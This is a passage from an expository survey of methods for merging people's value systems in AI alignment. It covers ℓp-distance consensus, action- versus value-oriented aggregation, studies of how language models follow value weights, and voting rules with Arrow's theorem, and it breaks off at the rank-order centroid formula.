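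This depends on where the formula puts the influence weight. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making* (Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2024) puts it inside the power, so at p = ∞ the consensus minimises the largest weighted gap. Suppose the town gives each of its three majority citizens twice the influence of each of the other two. The p = ∞ consensus on freedom stays at 0.57 under Lera-Leri and colleagues' formula, but under Salas-Molina and colleagues' formula it falls to 0.49, where twice the majority's gap equals the minority's gap. At p = 2, the latter formula also squares the influence weights, so a citizen with double influence counts four times as much and the consensus on freedom is 0.41 instead of 0.46.

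Using p = ∞ also causes a problem when the consensus contains several numbers. The score is the largest gap between anyone's number and the matching consensus number, so only the number on which people are most spread out has a definite answer. Among the European judgements, that is adoption under permissiveness, where countries range from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland. Even the midpoint leaves a gap of about 0.775. Judgements of divorce under permissiveness range only from −0.45 to 0.76, so any consensus value for divorce between about −0.015 and 0.325 keeps those gaps within 0.775 and is equally good.

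The two papers by Lera-Leri and colleagues unintentionally illustrate this. Both give −0.077 for adoption under permissiveness at p = ∞, but for divorce under permissiveness, the 2022 paper gives 0.234 and the 2024 paper gives 0.159. Both divorce figures are valid because they lie in the permitted range. Taking the midpoint for each number separately would remove the ambiguity, and the formula also approaches these midpoints as p grows. The town's figures for p = ∞ use them. Otherwise, freedom would still be 0.57, but safety could be anything from 0.13 to 0.28.

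### The Dutch energy consultation

The 2024 paper adds a second case, which uses value systems estimated for 795 participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân consultation on energy policy. The participants' priorities are expressed as rankings, so Lera-Leri and colleagues apply the same formula to the positions, where 1 is the top. All participants have equal influence, and the consensus positions can be fractions.

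| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues treat positions within 0.05 of each other as tied. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tie for first. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness is first, nature is second, and the other three values tie for third. At p = ∞, all five values tie at 3, the midpoint between first and last place. This is expected whenever each value comes first for somebody and last for somebody else. A large population will nearly always contain such people, so p = ∞ will tend to produce a complete tie regardless of how everyone else ranks the values.

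Setting p to 1 or ∞ works even worse for the second task, merging the tables of ones and zeros that mark which values are relevant to which policy options. At p = 2 the consensus is the mean, so each entry is the share of participants for whom the value is relevant to that option. The highest is 0.452, for leadership and the option in which the municipality takes charge, followed by 0.396 for self-determination and the option in which residents act for themselves. Because every entry is below 0.5, the consensus at p = 1 is all zeros. At p = ∞ every entry is 0.5. Neither of these two tables could help anyone choose a policy, so only the mean is usable.

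The paper also measures how raising p changes participants' distances from the consensus. For the rankings, the largest gap between a participant and the consensus falls from three places to two, while the average gap rises by up to 8%, which may seem a reasonable trade-off. For the tables of relevance, the largest gap falls from 1 to 0.5, but the average rises from about 0.09 to 0.5 because everyone ends up equally far from the consensus.

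To help with the choice of p, Lera-Leri and colleagues calculate a transition point, the p whose consensus is equally far from those at p = 1 and p = ∞. It is about 3 in the Dutch case and between 2 and 3 in the European one. The 2022 paper found that with influence by population, p = 2.5 was on the p = ∞ side for judgements but slightly on the p = 1 side for priorities. The researchers therefore advise plotting the distances first and choosing a p that falls on the same side for both judgements and priorities. This is a sensible check that p has the effect the designer intended, but a weak guide to which p is right, because a consensus halfway between two others has no special moral standing, and in the European case neither endpoint is fully determined.

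### Are "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" the right names?

Lera-Leri and colleagues follow González-Pachón and Romero in calling p = 1 utilitarian, after Jeremy Bentham's principle of the greatest total welfare, and p = ∞ egalitarian, after John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues use the same terms. A third principle, which González-Pachón and Romero attribute to Karl Marx, requires the consensus to be equally far from everyone. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave it out because it often has no solution. For example, no number is equally far from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7.

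The utilitarian label is correct if a person's loss equals the distance between the consensus and their own weights. This assumption is sometimes reasonable. If the town were splitting a budget in proportion to the consensus weights, for example, a citizen might want 34% spent on freedom and mind every percentage point of deviation equally. The median would then minimise the citizens' total loss.

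Usually, though, the purpose of value weights is to score actions. A person's welfare from an action is then the score it gets with that person's weights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* shows that when scores are weighted sums, the average of everyone's scores for an outcome equals the outcome's score under the average weights. So a system that maximises total welfare should use the mean (p = 2).

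This holds for the town's street cameras. Three citizens score them at 0.084 and two at −0.44, an average of about −0.126. With the mean weights, the score is 0.236 × 0.8 − 0.524 × 0.6, which is also about −0.126. With the median weights, it is 0.084. The supposedly utilitarian consensus, which uses the median weights, therefore favours cameras that reduce the town's total welfare, if the citizens' scores are comparable.

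*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), a study of how people think preferences should be combined, describes a familiar complaint about adding up utilities, that a minority with strong enough opinions can outweigh everyone else. It calls this fanaticism. The median, which p = 1 gives, has the opposite fault, because a minority can't affect it however strongly its members feel. If p = 1 were utilitarian in the usual sense, it should be open to the complaint of fanaticism.

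The egalitarian label also fits poorly. Rawls was concerned with how well off people are, whereas p = ∞ minimises the largest gap between any person's weight for a single value and the consensus weight. Someone who differs moderately from the consensus on every value can be further from it overall than someone who differs sharply on one, but only the sharp difference counts. And people who are far from the consensus needn't be badly off. A citizen with weights of 0.90 for safety, 0.07 for freedom and 0.03 for fairness is far from the median, but would be very happy with the cameras that the median weights favour.

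Salas-Molina and colleagues illustrate the two principles with a city that must choose between a new parking lot and a bike lane. They say that p = 1 corresponds to the parking lot, because most residents drive, and p = ∞ to the bike lane, because it benefits the worst-off group, the cyclists. But the distance formula doesn't favour the bike lane at p = ∞. If a preference for the parking lot is 1 and a preference for the bike lane is 0, the p = ∞ consensus is 0.5. If the city has to build one or the other, the largest gap between the decision and any resident's preference is 1 either way. Reaching the Rawlsian answer requires knowing that cyclists are worse off than drivers, and distances between preferences don't contain that information.

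The names describe assumptions about welfare that a designer has to defend separately. Calling the three main cases the median, the mean and the midpoint is safer, because these terms make clear what the designer has calculated.

### Choosing p, or combining several

Even if the names are wrong, the choice of p has moral consequences. Salas-Molina, Pla-Santamaria and colleagues argue that whoever sets this parameter in multi-objective models in economics and finance implicitly selects a principle for making decisions. Wu and Bodhwani make a similar point about aggregation rules for language models. They suggest that predictive accuracy alone isn't enough reason to choose a rule in high-stakes settings, where the rule may need justification through public participation or an institution.

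Salas-Molina and colleagues avoid choosing a single p by combining several. They look for the consensus that minimises a weighted sum of the distance scores for each p. They imagine groups of stakeholders that each support a different principle, with the groups' sizes setting the weights. They tested this on a forest plan in Lycksele, Sweden, for which seven recreational users of the forest had compared five criteria in pairs.

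Simple addition failed. The score at p = 1 is a total over all the gaps, and came to 184.17, whereas the score at p = ∞ is a single gap and came to 4. With equal weights, the combined consensus was exactly the same as for p = 1 alone. Salas-Molina and colleagues therefore divide each score by the lowest value it can reach on its own, so that both start from 1. The results, in the units of the original comparisons, were:

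| Values of p | Largest gap | Average gap | Variance of the gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.00 | 1.05 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 4.57 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| ∞ | 4.00 | 3.03 | 1.75 |
| 1 and ∞, rescaled | 4.00 | 1.13 | 1.92 |
| 1, 2 and ∞, rescaled | 4.00 | 1.15 | 1.70 |

Combining p = 1 and p = ∞ keeps the largest gap at 4.00 and cuts the average from 3.03 to 1.13, so much of the high average under p = ∞ alone was avoidable. p = ∞ fixes only the comparison on which people are furthest apart, and the algorithm can leave the others almost anywhere. That is reason enough for a designer who wants to protect the most distant people to add a second criterion. A second criterion wouldn't help in the Dutch tables of ones and zeros, because every entry has the same spread and p = ∞ fixes them all at 0.5.

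Anyone using the combined method must still decide which values of p to include and how much each should count. Salas-Molina and colleagues concede that values other than 1, 2 and ∞ are hard to interpret. In their data, any p of 3 or more gave much the same result as ∞, but in the Dutch data the consensus kept changing noticeably until p was well above 10.

### Letting the participants choose

Trevorrow and Ajmeri (2025), in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, take the choice away from the designer. Participants state how strongly they prefer egalitarianism to utilitarianism, as well as their values. The method then works as follows:

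1. Merge the participants' preferences between the two principles using p = 1, then 1.1, 1.2 and so on, until the result changes by less than 0.005.
2. Average all these results.
3. Pick the p whose result is closest to the average.
4. Use that p to merge the participants' values and judgements.

The first two steps respond to a regress, since merging people's views about p already requires a value of p. Averaging over many values of p avoids picking one, although Trevorrow and Ajmeri accept that some bias remains.

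A more serious difficulty is that the method gives people a say over p but apparently doesn't respond to which principle they prefer, as it should. On this description, the chosen p depends instead on how spread out their answers are. If everyone reversed their answer, so that a preference of 0.8 for egalitarianism became 0.2, every merged result would be reversed too, and the same p would still be closest to the average. If everyone were completely egalitarian, all the merged results would be identical and the search would stop almost immediately, at the utilitarian end of the scale.

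Trevorrow and Ajmeri tested the method on countries' average answers to the 2016 European Social Survey. The values were traditionalism and hedonism, and the action was an EU-wide social benefit scheme. For the principles, they used a question about whether a fair society needs small differences in living standards, counting agreement as egalitarian and disagreement as utilitarian. They acknowledge that the question wasn't designed for this purpose. It concerns how income is distributed, not how to merge values. They assume that nobody misstates a principle to help their own values win.

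The method selected p = 2.5. Trevorrow and Ajmeri compared the result with four alternatives: p = 1, p = 10 as a stand-in for ∞, the transition point of 2.2, and the combined method of Salas-Molina and colleagues. They counted each country as voting for the consensus closest to its own value system. The participants' p of 2.5 got 10 of the 23 first-choice votes, the transition point got 7, p = 1 got 4, and the other two got 1 each. The participants' p also came first when countries ranked all five options, with 76 points to the transition point's 70.

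This is weak evidence for the method. All five methods gave traditionalism a consensus preference between 0.35 and 0.37, so tiny differences decided the votes. The median distance between a country and the consensus was 0.114 for the participants' p, against 0.062 for the transition point and 0.076 for the combined method. Trevorrow and Ajmeri also ran eight tests with invented preferences about principles, and the transition point won seven of them. The participants' p won only when people's principles closely matched their values.

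The votes may also be the wrong test, because they measure only how close the consensus is to a country's values and judgements, not which principle the country prefers. A person might want a rule that protects outliers even though it moves the consensus away from their own values, and respecting that wish would count as a failure under this test.

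## From consensus weights to decisions

The methods in the previous section are designed to produce consensus weights close to everyone's own. But the resulting decisions are what affect people, and two sets of weights equally far from a person's own can lead to opposite decisions. For example, one of the town's three majority citizens has weights of 0.36 for safety, 0.34 for freedom and 0.30 for fairness, which give street cameras a score of 0.084. Moving 0.1 of the weight from freedom to fairness raises the score to 0.144. Moving the same amount from safety to freedom lowers it to -0.056, so a decision based on those weights would be to reject cameras that the citizen wants.

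In the master's thesis that argues for weights over rankings, Abia Alonso objects that earlier aggregation methods have no principle connecting merged values to actions. The thesis compares a method that works on weights with one that works on scores.

### Distance between weights and distance between scores

Value-oriented aggregation is the ℓp distance method with equal influence for everyone and consensus weights c(v) that must be non-negative and add up to one. It minimises:

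( Σᵢ Σᵥ |wᵢ(v) − c(v)|ᵖ )^(1/p)

Action-oriented aggregation has the same restrictions on the weights, but minimises the distance between scores:

( Σᵢ Σₐ |sᵢ(a) − s(a)|ᵖ )^(1/p)

Here sᵢ(a) is person i's score for action a, and s(a) = Σᵥ c(v) · j(v, a) is the score from the consensus weights. Everyone has the same judgements j(v, a), so people's scores differ only because their weights do. The full formula has a second term for the scores of not acting, which the thesis sets to zero in its proofs and its main examples.

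The two methods agree in three cases:

- When p = 2, the average weights solve both, because they also give every action its average score.
- With two values, the gap between two people's scores is the gap between their weights on the first value, multiplied by the difference between the two values' judgements. That multiplier is the same for everyone, so minimising one distance also minimises the other.
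- With two people, the average weights are halfway between them on every value, and the resulting scores are halfway between theirs on every action. No other consensus does better under either method.

The town can't separate the methods either, because its five citizens hold only two different sets of weights.

### Commuting by car

The smallest case where the methods can differ has three people and three values. In the thesis's example, one person cares only about individual freedom, one only about the environment, and one only about transport efficiency. The only action is commuting by private car, in a city whose roads can't carry everyone. It scores 1 on freedom and -1 on the other two values, so the three people score it 1, -1 and -1.

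According to the thesis, value-oriented aggregation gives each value a third of the weight at every p, and driving scores -0.33. Under action-oriented aggregation, the consensus score is the median, mean or midpoint of the three people's scores:

| p | Score for driving | Weights in the thesis (freedom, environment, efficiency) | Other weights with the same score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | -1 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 1, 0 |
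| 2 | -0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67, 0 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0, 0.50 |

So the methods disagree about driving itself. At p = ∞, for example, the action-oriented consensus is neutral, while the value-oriented one is against.

### Is there a single best set of weights?

The thesis claims to prove that action-oriented aggregation has exactly one solution whenever p is above 1. Its own commuting example is a counterexample. Because the weights add up to one, the consensus score for driving is:

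c(freedom) − c(environment) − c(efficiency) = 2 · c(freedom) − 1

Only the weight on freedom matters. The thesis divides the remaining weight evenly between the environment and efficiency, but any other division is equally good, as the last column of the table shows.

The proof relies on strict convexity, which means roughly that the distance is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. For any finite p above 1, the distance is strictly convex as a function of the scores. But different weights can produce the same scores, so it may not be strictly convex as a function of the weights, and more than one set of weights can minimize it.

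Value-oriented aggregation has a similar problem at p = 1. In the commuting example, every permitted set of weights has a total distance of 4 from the three people. The thesis allows for ties at p = 1 but predicts that the tied solutions will be close together. Here they include both putting all the weight on freedom, which favours driving, and putting none on it.

In general, a designer with n values has n − 1 weights to determine, since the last one follows from the total. Each action supplies one score, so the designer needs at least n − 1 actions, with judgements that differ enough. The thesis's test on 36 European countries has four values and only two actions, which is one too few. For religiousness, permissiveness, liberalism and conservatism, in that order, the judgements are -0.01, 0.51, 0.37 and 0.16 for divorce, and -0.29, 0.20, 0.11 and -0.17 for adoption by same-sex couples.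 The table compares three sets of weights at p = ∞:

| | Religiousness | Permissiveness | Liberalism | Conservatism | Divorce score | Adoption score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value-oriented | 0.285 | 0.215 | 0.237 | 0.263 | 0.237 | -0.058 |
| Action-oriented | 0.257 | 0.090 | 0.341 | 0.312 | 0.219 | -0.072 |
| Equally good alternative | 0.379 | 0.224 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.219 | -0.072 |

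The second and third rows give the same scores, but the second puts liberalism first and the third puts religiousness first, so the action-oriented order of values is arbitrary here. The thesis highlights the large changes in permissiveness and liberalism between the first two rows, but the two methods' scores differ by less than 0.02. The order is also arbitrary at p = 2. The thesis reports the average weights, but equally good weights range from about (0.49, 0.49, 0, 0.02) to about (0.04, 0, 0.46, 0.50).

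The comparisons on random data have the same weakness. They cover two to ten people, two to ten values and one to ten actions. With ten values and at least three people, the methods never gave the same order of values at p = 1. However, determining the weights of ten values takes at least five actions, even if each action supplies two scores, one for acting and one for not acting. With fewer actions, several answers tie, and part of the disagreement may come from which one the software happened to return. At p = 2 it always returned the average, probably because its search started there.

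Much of the thesis is still right. The three cases of agreement hold if "solves" means "is one of the best answers". The methods also differ for reasons other than ties. In one random example with four people, five values and five actions, which is enough to determine the weights, the methods still gave clearly different weights and orders at p = 10. For any p strictly between 1 and ∞, the consensus scores are unique, so a town that uses the weights only to choose among the listed actions will make the same decisions whichever tied set of weights it picks.

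But the town can't treat those weights as its priorities or apply them to new actions. In the commuting example at p = 1, a proposed ring road that scores -0.8 on environment and 0.8 on efficiency could have an overall score anywhere from -0.8 to 0.8, depending on which tied weights the designer chose. A sensible fix would be to choose the tied set closest to people's own weights, which at p = 2 is always the average.

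### Minimal decision divergence

In the thesis, the goal is to find consensus scores that differ as little as possible from people's own scores. In their 2025 paper, Abia Alonso and colleagues instead proposed minimal decision divergence, a principle about decisions. Abia Alonso had already used the name in a talk in December 2024. In participatory budgeting, each citizen's value system would lead to a particular list of funded proposals, and the best consensus is the one whose list is most similar to the citizens' lists. The researchers suggest building this similarity into the distance between value systems, but they leave the method to future work.

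A system whose scores are close to people's own can still make decisions that most of them disagree with. The town's mean weights give cameras a score of -0.126, so the system rejects them, although three of the five citizens would approve them. If we measure divergence by the number of people who would have decided differently, the town should install the cameras. The principle then becomes a majority vote, which ignores how strongly the other two citizens object.

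Sometimes no set of weights can follow every majority. Suppose three people each care about a different value, and there are three proposals. Each proposal is slightly good for two of the values (0.1) and very bad for the third (-1), which is a different value each time. Two of the three people support each proposal. But the three proposals' scores add up to -0.8 under any consensus weights, so the consensus must reject at least one.

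Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say they implement the principle by letting each person set bounds on how far the group's value system may differ from their own. This limits how much scores can change, but it doesn't minimise the difference in decisions. A citizen who accepted a shift of 0.1 in weights could still see the decision on cameras reversed.

Abia Alonso recommends action-oriented aggregation when the possible actions are known and their consequences are the main concern, as in participatory budgeting or disaster response. Value-oriented aggregation suits cases where nobody has listed the actions, such as merging the priorities of a charity's donors. The ties strengthen the second recommendation, because action-oriented weights are unreliable for anything the listed actions don't test. Abia Alonso and colleagues add that methods built for one kind of decision need more data and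 computing, so a small municipality may reasonably settle for a general one. At p = 2 the average works for both, so the designer doesn't have to choose between them.

### Impact space

A designer could also look for the model that does people the most good, rather than the consensus closest to them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies this for models that choose between two options at a time. The paper describes options by features, such as how long a kidney patient has waited, which play the role of values. Each person n has a list of numbers θₙ, one for each feature. The value they place on an option is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its number. Unlike value weights, the numbers can be negative and needn't add up to one. The model has its own list θ, and the more one option's total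 under θ exceeds the other's, the more likely the model is to choose it.

A person's welfare is what they gain on average compared with a model that flips a coin. Welfare doesn't rise in proportion to θ, because the probabilities level off near 0 and 1, and this makes it awkward to search for the best θ directly. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore work with the model's impact:

ψ = average over all choices of (P − ½) · α

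Here α is the difference between the two options' features, and P is the probability that the model picks the first option. The impact, ψ, is how much more of each feature the model's choices deliver than coin flips would. Person n's welfare is θₙ · ψ, which multiplies the person's number for each feature by the impact on that feature and adds the results. Total welfare is a weighted sum of these, so it is linear in ψ. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, so finding the best one is a standard problem called a linear programme. Each impact inside the shape comes from exactly one θ in the space that the model's choices span. Abia Alonso's uniqueness proof lacks a restriction like this on θ.

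With no further constraints, the best policy is to average everyone's numbers and always choose the option with the higher average. The linear form becomes more useful when the designer also wants to limit harm. Suppose the town can only install cameras or do nothing, which scores 0. Compared with a coin flip, rejecting the cameras lowers each majority citizen's score by 0.042 and raises the score of each of the other two by 0.22. If nobody may lose more than 0.02 relative to the coin flip, the best policy is to install the cameras with a probability of about 26%, and the total gain falls from 0.31 to 0.15. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a limit works like giving extra influence to the people who would otherwise fall below it.

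They tested the framework on people's choices in four areas. The table shows how much of the best possible total welfare a simple rule loses. For each choice, the rule picks a person at random and does what that person would do, so nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a choice, where 1 means everyone agrees.

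| Choices | Features | Welfare lost | Majority margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which patient gets a kidney | 5 | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Which language-model response is better | 15 | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Who receives donated food | 7 | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom to save in trolley problems | 20 | 41.8% | 0.41 |

In theory, the random rule can lose nearly all of the possible welfare when a few people care greatly about something that most people mildly oppose. The data contain nothing that extreme. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agree on whether each feature counts for or against an option and differ on how much it counts. Yet the food data show a larger loss than the language-model data, where people also disagree on whether a feature counts for or against an option. People who agree that both poverty and a short delivery distance matter can still choose differently when the poorer recipient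 lives further away. The food data also come from only 19 people.

The language-model data cover 2,387 people. Even when the model maximised total welfare, some of them did worse than they would have under coin flips. Limits on harm prevented this but lowered average welfare, mostly because of the few people whose limits affected the outcome.

These results depend on the assumption that preferences are weighted sums of the chosen features. Wojtowicz and colleagues checked this by adding squared terms, and kidneys were the only area where both measures of predictive fit improved. Ignoring the squared terms reduced welfare by at most 4% in any of the four areas. The trolley-problem weights still look unreliable. They correctly predicted 60% of held-out choices, and the predicted probabilities had a log loss of 1.005, which is worse than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. Some of the disagreement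 in the trolley-problem row of the table may therefore be noise.

### Can language models follow value weights?

Unlike a formula, which applies a set of weights exactly, a language model has to interpret them. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) measured how well ten models express values at a requested strength. It used 500 prompts and 32 values from four theories, which cover Schwartz's basic values, moral foundations, duties and rights. The instructions ranged from -2 ("strongly rejects" the value) to +2 ("strongly values" it). Another model ranked each response against reference texts of known strength, which gave a score from -10 to 10. The study used rankings because direct ratings were unstable. When different models rated the texts directly, they disagreed on whether a text supported or opposed a value for 48% of texts, compared with 29% when they ranked them.

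The models responded unevenly:

- Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet hardly moved on prosocial values such as benevolence, even when told to reject them strongly.
- Qwen3 and gpt-oss followed positive instructions but responded only weakly to negative ones.
- GPT-4.1 and Mistral 3.1 moved moderately in both directions.
- Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved the most.

The results also depended on the value. Conformity barely changed in either direction, while hedonism and most rights rose on request but were hard to lower. Security mostly fell, because the models already expressed it strongly by default.

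Value weights can't be negative, and a weight of zero means ignoring a value rather than opposing it, so resistance to negative instructions is not a serious problem for them. Kim and colleagues' results from asking for several values at once are more worrying. The models combined pairs of similar values roughly as requested, but when two values were opposed, they tended to favour one. With five values at strengths of 2, 1, 1, -1 and -2, the value set to 2 dominated the response. When that value was universalism, conformity could fall even if its target was positive. A model given the town's mean weights of 0.24 for safety, 0.52 for freedom and 0.24 for fairness might therefore write almost entirely about freedom.

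The study doesn't test that directly, since its targets set how strongly a response should express each value, not how to trade one value against another. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In a more practical test, the researchers gave three of the models value profiles of demographic groups and had them predict the groups' survey answers. Profiles of Schwartz's values raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points compared with naming only the group.

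A designer can avoid much of the problem by keeping the weights out of the prompt. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model score each response on each attribute, then used a formula to pick the response closest to a target profile. They compared this with describing the profile in the prompt and letting the model choose. On a dataset with two responses per question and five attributes, such as helpfulness and complexity, the formula picked the right response 59% of the time with a small model and 68% with a larger one. The corresponding figures for prompting were 52% and 57%. With the smaller models, prompting was no better than chance when the profile included all five attributes.

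The target profiles in this test are also levels, so a response can lose for showing more of an attribute than the target level. For value weights, the designer would replace the distance with the weighted sum of judgements. The formula would then apply the town's weights exactly, and any errors would come from the model's judgements of how well each response serves each value. Adams and colleagues point out that the designer can also store the model's scores and reuse them when the target changes. A town that revised its weights wouldn't need to run the model again.

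## Merging rankings and votes

The distance methods work best with value weights, but a town may have only its citizens' rankings. In the invented town, three citizens rank safety first, then freedom, then fairness, and the other two rank freedom first, then fairness, then safety. Even in a town this small, the standard voting rules put different values first.

### Majority comparison, Copeland, Borda and Kemeny

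Majority comparison takes two values at a time and ranks one above the other if most people do. In the town, safety wins both its contests 3 to 2 and freedom beats fairness 5 to 0, so the order is safety, freedom, fairness.

Copeland's rule ranks the values by how many of these contests each one wins. Safety wins two, freedom one and fairness none, so the order is the same. A 5 to 0 win counts the same as a 3 to 2 win.

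Borda's rule gives points for position. With three values, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0:

- safety: 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6
- freedom: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7
- fairness: 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

The Borda count puts freedom first. A value gets one point each time someone prefers it to another value, so margins matter. Freedom gets 7 points, with 2 from its narrow loss to safety and 5 from its unanimous win over fairness. Safety gets 6 points, with 3 from each of its two narrow wins.

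Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with everyone's rankings, counting one disagreement each time a person orders a pair of values the other way. The order safety, freedom, fairness has 4 disagreements, two with each minority citizen. Putting freedom first and safety second has 5, and the minority's order has 6. Kemeny's rule therefore follows the majority, as it does whenever the majority comparisons form a ranking.

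Two of these rules are closely related to ℓp aggregation. Borda's rule orders values by their average position, so Lera-Leri and colleagues' p = 2 consensus for the Dutch energy consultation was in effect a Borda count. Kemeny's rule minimises a total distance, as p = 1 does, but it measures distance by counting the pairs of values that two rankings order differently, instead of comparing positions, and it considers only complete rankings.

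*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes Borda's rule as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. This fits the town, where nobody ranks freedom last. The usual criticism is that the rule rewards bland options over ones that people either love or hate. Borda's rule matters for AI because, under idealised conditions, the standard way of training language models on human comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores.

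### Majority cycles

Majority comparison doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose three people have these orders:

- safety, freedom, fairness
- freedom, fairness, safety
- fairness, safety, freedom

Safety beats freedom 2 to 1, freedom beats fairness 2 to 1, and fairness beats safety 2 to 1. Whichever value the group puts first, a majority prefers another one. If the group votes on one pair and then puts the winner against the remaining value, whoever sets the order of votes can choose the result. Fairness wins if the first vote is between safety and freedom, and safety wins if it is between freedom and fairness.

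The town already has the first two of these orders. If two newcomers arrive with the third, safety beats freedom 5 to 2, freedom beats fairness 5 to 2, and fairness beats safety 4 to 3. Copeland's rule then gives a three-way tie, with one win each. Borda's rule puts safety first with 8 points, followed by freedom with 7 and fairness with 6. Kemeny's rule gives the same order as Borda's, because that order overrules only the narrowest majority.

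### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could avoid problems like these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for a rule that turns people's rankings into a consensus. In plain words, they are:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for any rankings that people might submit.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
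- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone puts one value above another, so does the consensus.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose preferences the consensus always follows.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the consensus order of two values depends only on how people order those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are more than two values to rank. One way to prove it is to show that any rule that meets the other four conditions has a dictator. Call a group decisive if the consensus puts one value above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else thinks. By the Pareto condition, the whole population is decisive. The proof then shrinks this group:

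1. **Control of one pair spreads to every pair.** Suppose a group gets safety above freedom even though everyone else wants the reverse. Let its members rank safety, freedom, fairness, and let everyone else put freedom above the other two values. The consensus has safety above freedom because the group wins that pair, and freedom above fairness because everyone agrees. It must then have safety above fairness, however the others order those two. By independence, the group therefore controls that pair as well. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.
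2. **Every decisive group of two or more contains a smaller one.** Divide the group into a safety camp, which ranks safety, freedom, fairness, and a freedom camp, which ranks freedom, fairness, safety. Let everyone outside the group rank fairness, safety, freedom. These are the three orders from the cycle. Both camps put freedom above fairness, so the consensus does too. If the consensus also has safety above fairness, the safety camp has got its way against everyone else, and by step 1 it is decisive. Otherwise fairness is at least level with safety, which places freedom above safety. Only the freedom camp wanted that, so the freedom camp is decisive.
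3. **Repeat until one person is left.** That person is a dictator.

Majority comparison violates social ordering because it can produce cycles. The other three rules always produce a ranking but violate independence. The seven-person town shows this for Copeland's and Kemeny's rules. Copeland's rule ties safety and fairness, and Kemeny's puts safety ahead. If everyone moves freedom to the bottom of their list without changing how they rank safety against fairness, the cycle disappears and both rules put fairness ahead.

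Under the Borda rule, suppose the two minority citizens in the original town swap their lower two values and rank freedom, safety, fairness. All five citizens still order safety and freedom as before, yet safety now beats freedom by 8 points to 7. This also makes the rule easy to manipulate. If the two citizens sincerely held this new order, they could make freedom win by pretending to rank safety last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borda reportedly replied to this objection that his scheme was intended for honest people.

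Preventing manipulation is a good reason to want independence, but the condition also throws away information. Someone who ranks fairness between freedom and safety may well see a larger gap between those two than someone who ranks them next to each other. This guess is correct in the town, but it could be wrong elsewhere. If the three majority citizens gave safety a weight of 0.90, freedom 0.07 and fairness 0.03, Borda's rule would still put freedom first, although the average weights would be 0.56 for safety and 0.36 for freedom.

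### What the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, but some populations never produce the combinations that cause problems. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority comparison always gives a ranking if the number of voters is odd and preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite. The original town meets this condition if freedom is placed between safety and fairness. The newcomers break it, because they prefer both ends, fairness and safety, to freedom. Single-peaked preferences are plausible for a budget or a speed limit, but it is harder to see why people's values would all lie along one line.

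The theorem also covers only ordinal input. Arrow excluded strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. If people report strength of preference on comparable scales, a method can meet all of his conditions. Averaging value weights, for example, always gives an order, respects unanimity, has no dictator, and compares safety with freedom using only the weights on those two values. But the weights must mean the same thing for everyone, because Amartya Sen proved that no method can meet all the conditions when strengths can't be compared between people.

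Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to have people grade each option, for example as "good", "acceptable" or "poor". Grades contain more information than a ranking without measuring the exact strength of preferences, and ordering the options by their median grade satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem doesn't cover this kind of voting. However, grades also need a shared meaning. If one person's "good" is another's "acceptable", and the thresholds between grades can vary widely, grades give the rule no more usable information than rankings do, and a closely related theorem applies.

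A similar problem can arise within one person's value system. If safety, freedom and fairness each only rank the available actions, their rankings are like voters' ballots, and the person needs a rule for combining them. Judgements from -1 to 1 avoid this problem because they also show how strong each judgement is. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to moral values anyway. In her view, a value can rank a given set of actions in only one way, so a rule for combining values doesn't have to handle every possible set of rankings.

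### Turning rankings into weights

A designer who has rankings but needs weights can assume some. The most common formula is the rank-order centroid, which gives the value in position r, out of K values, a weight of:

w(r) = (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/K) / K

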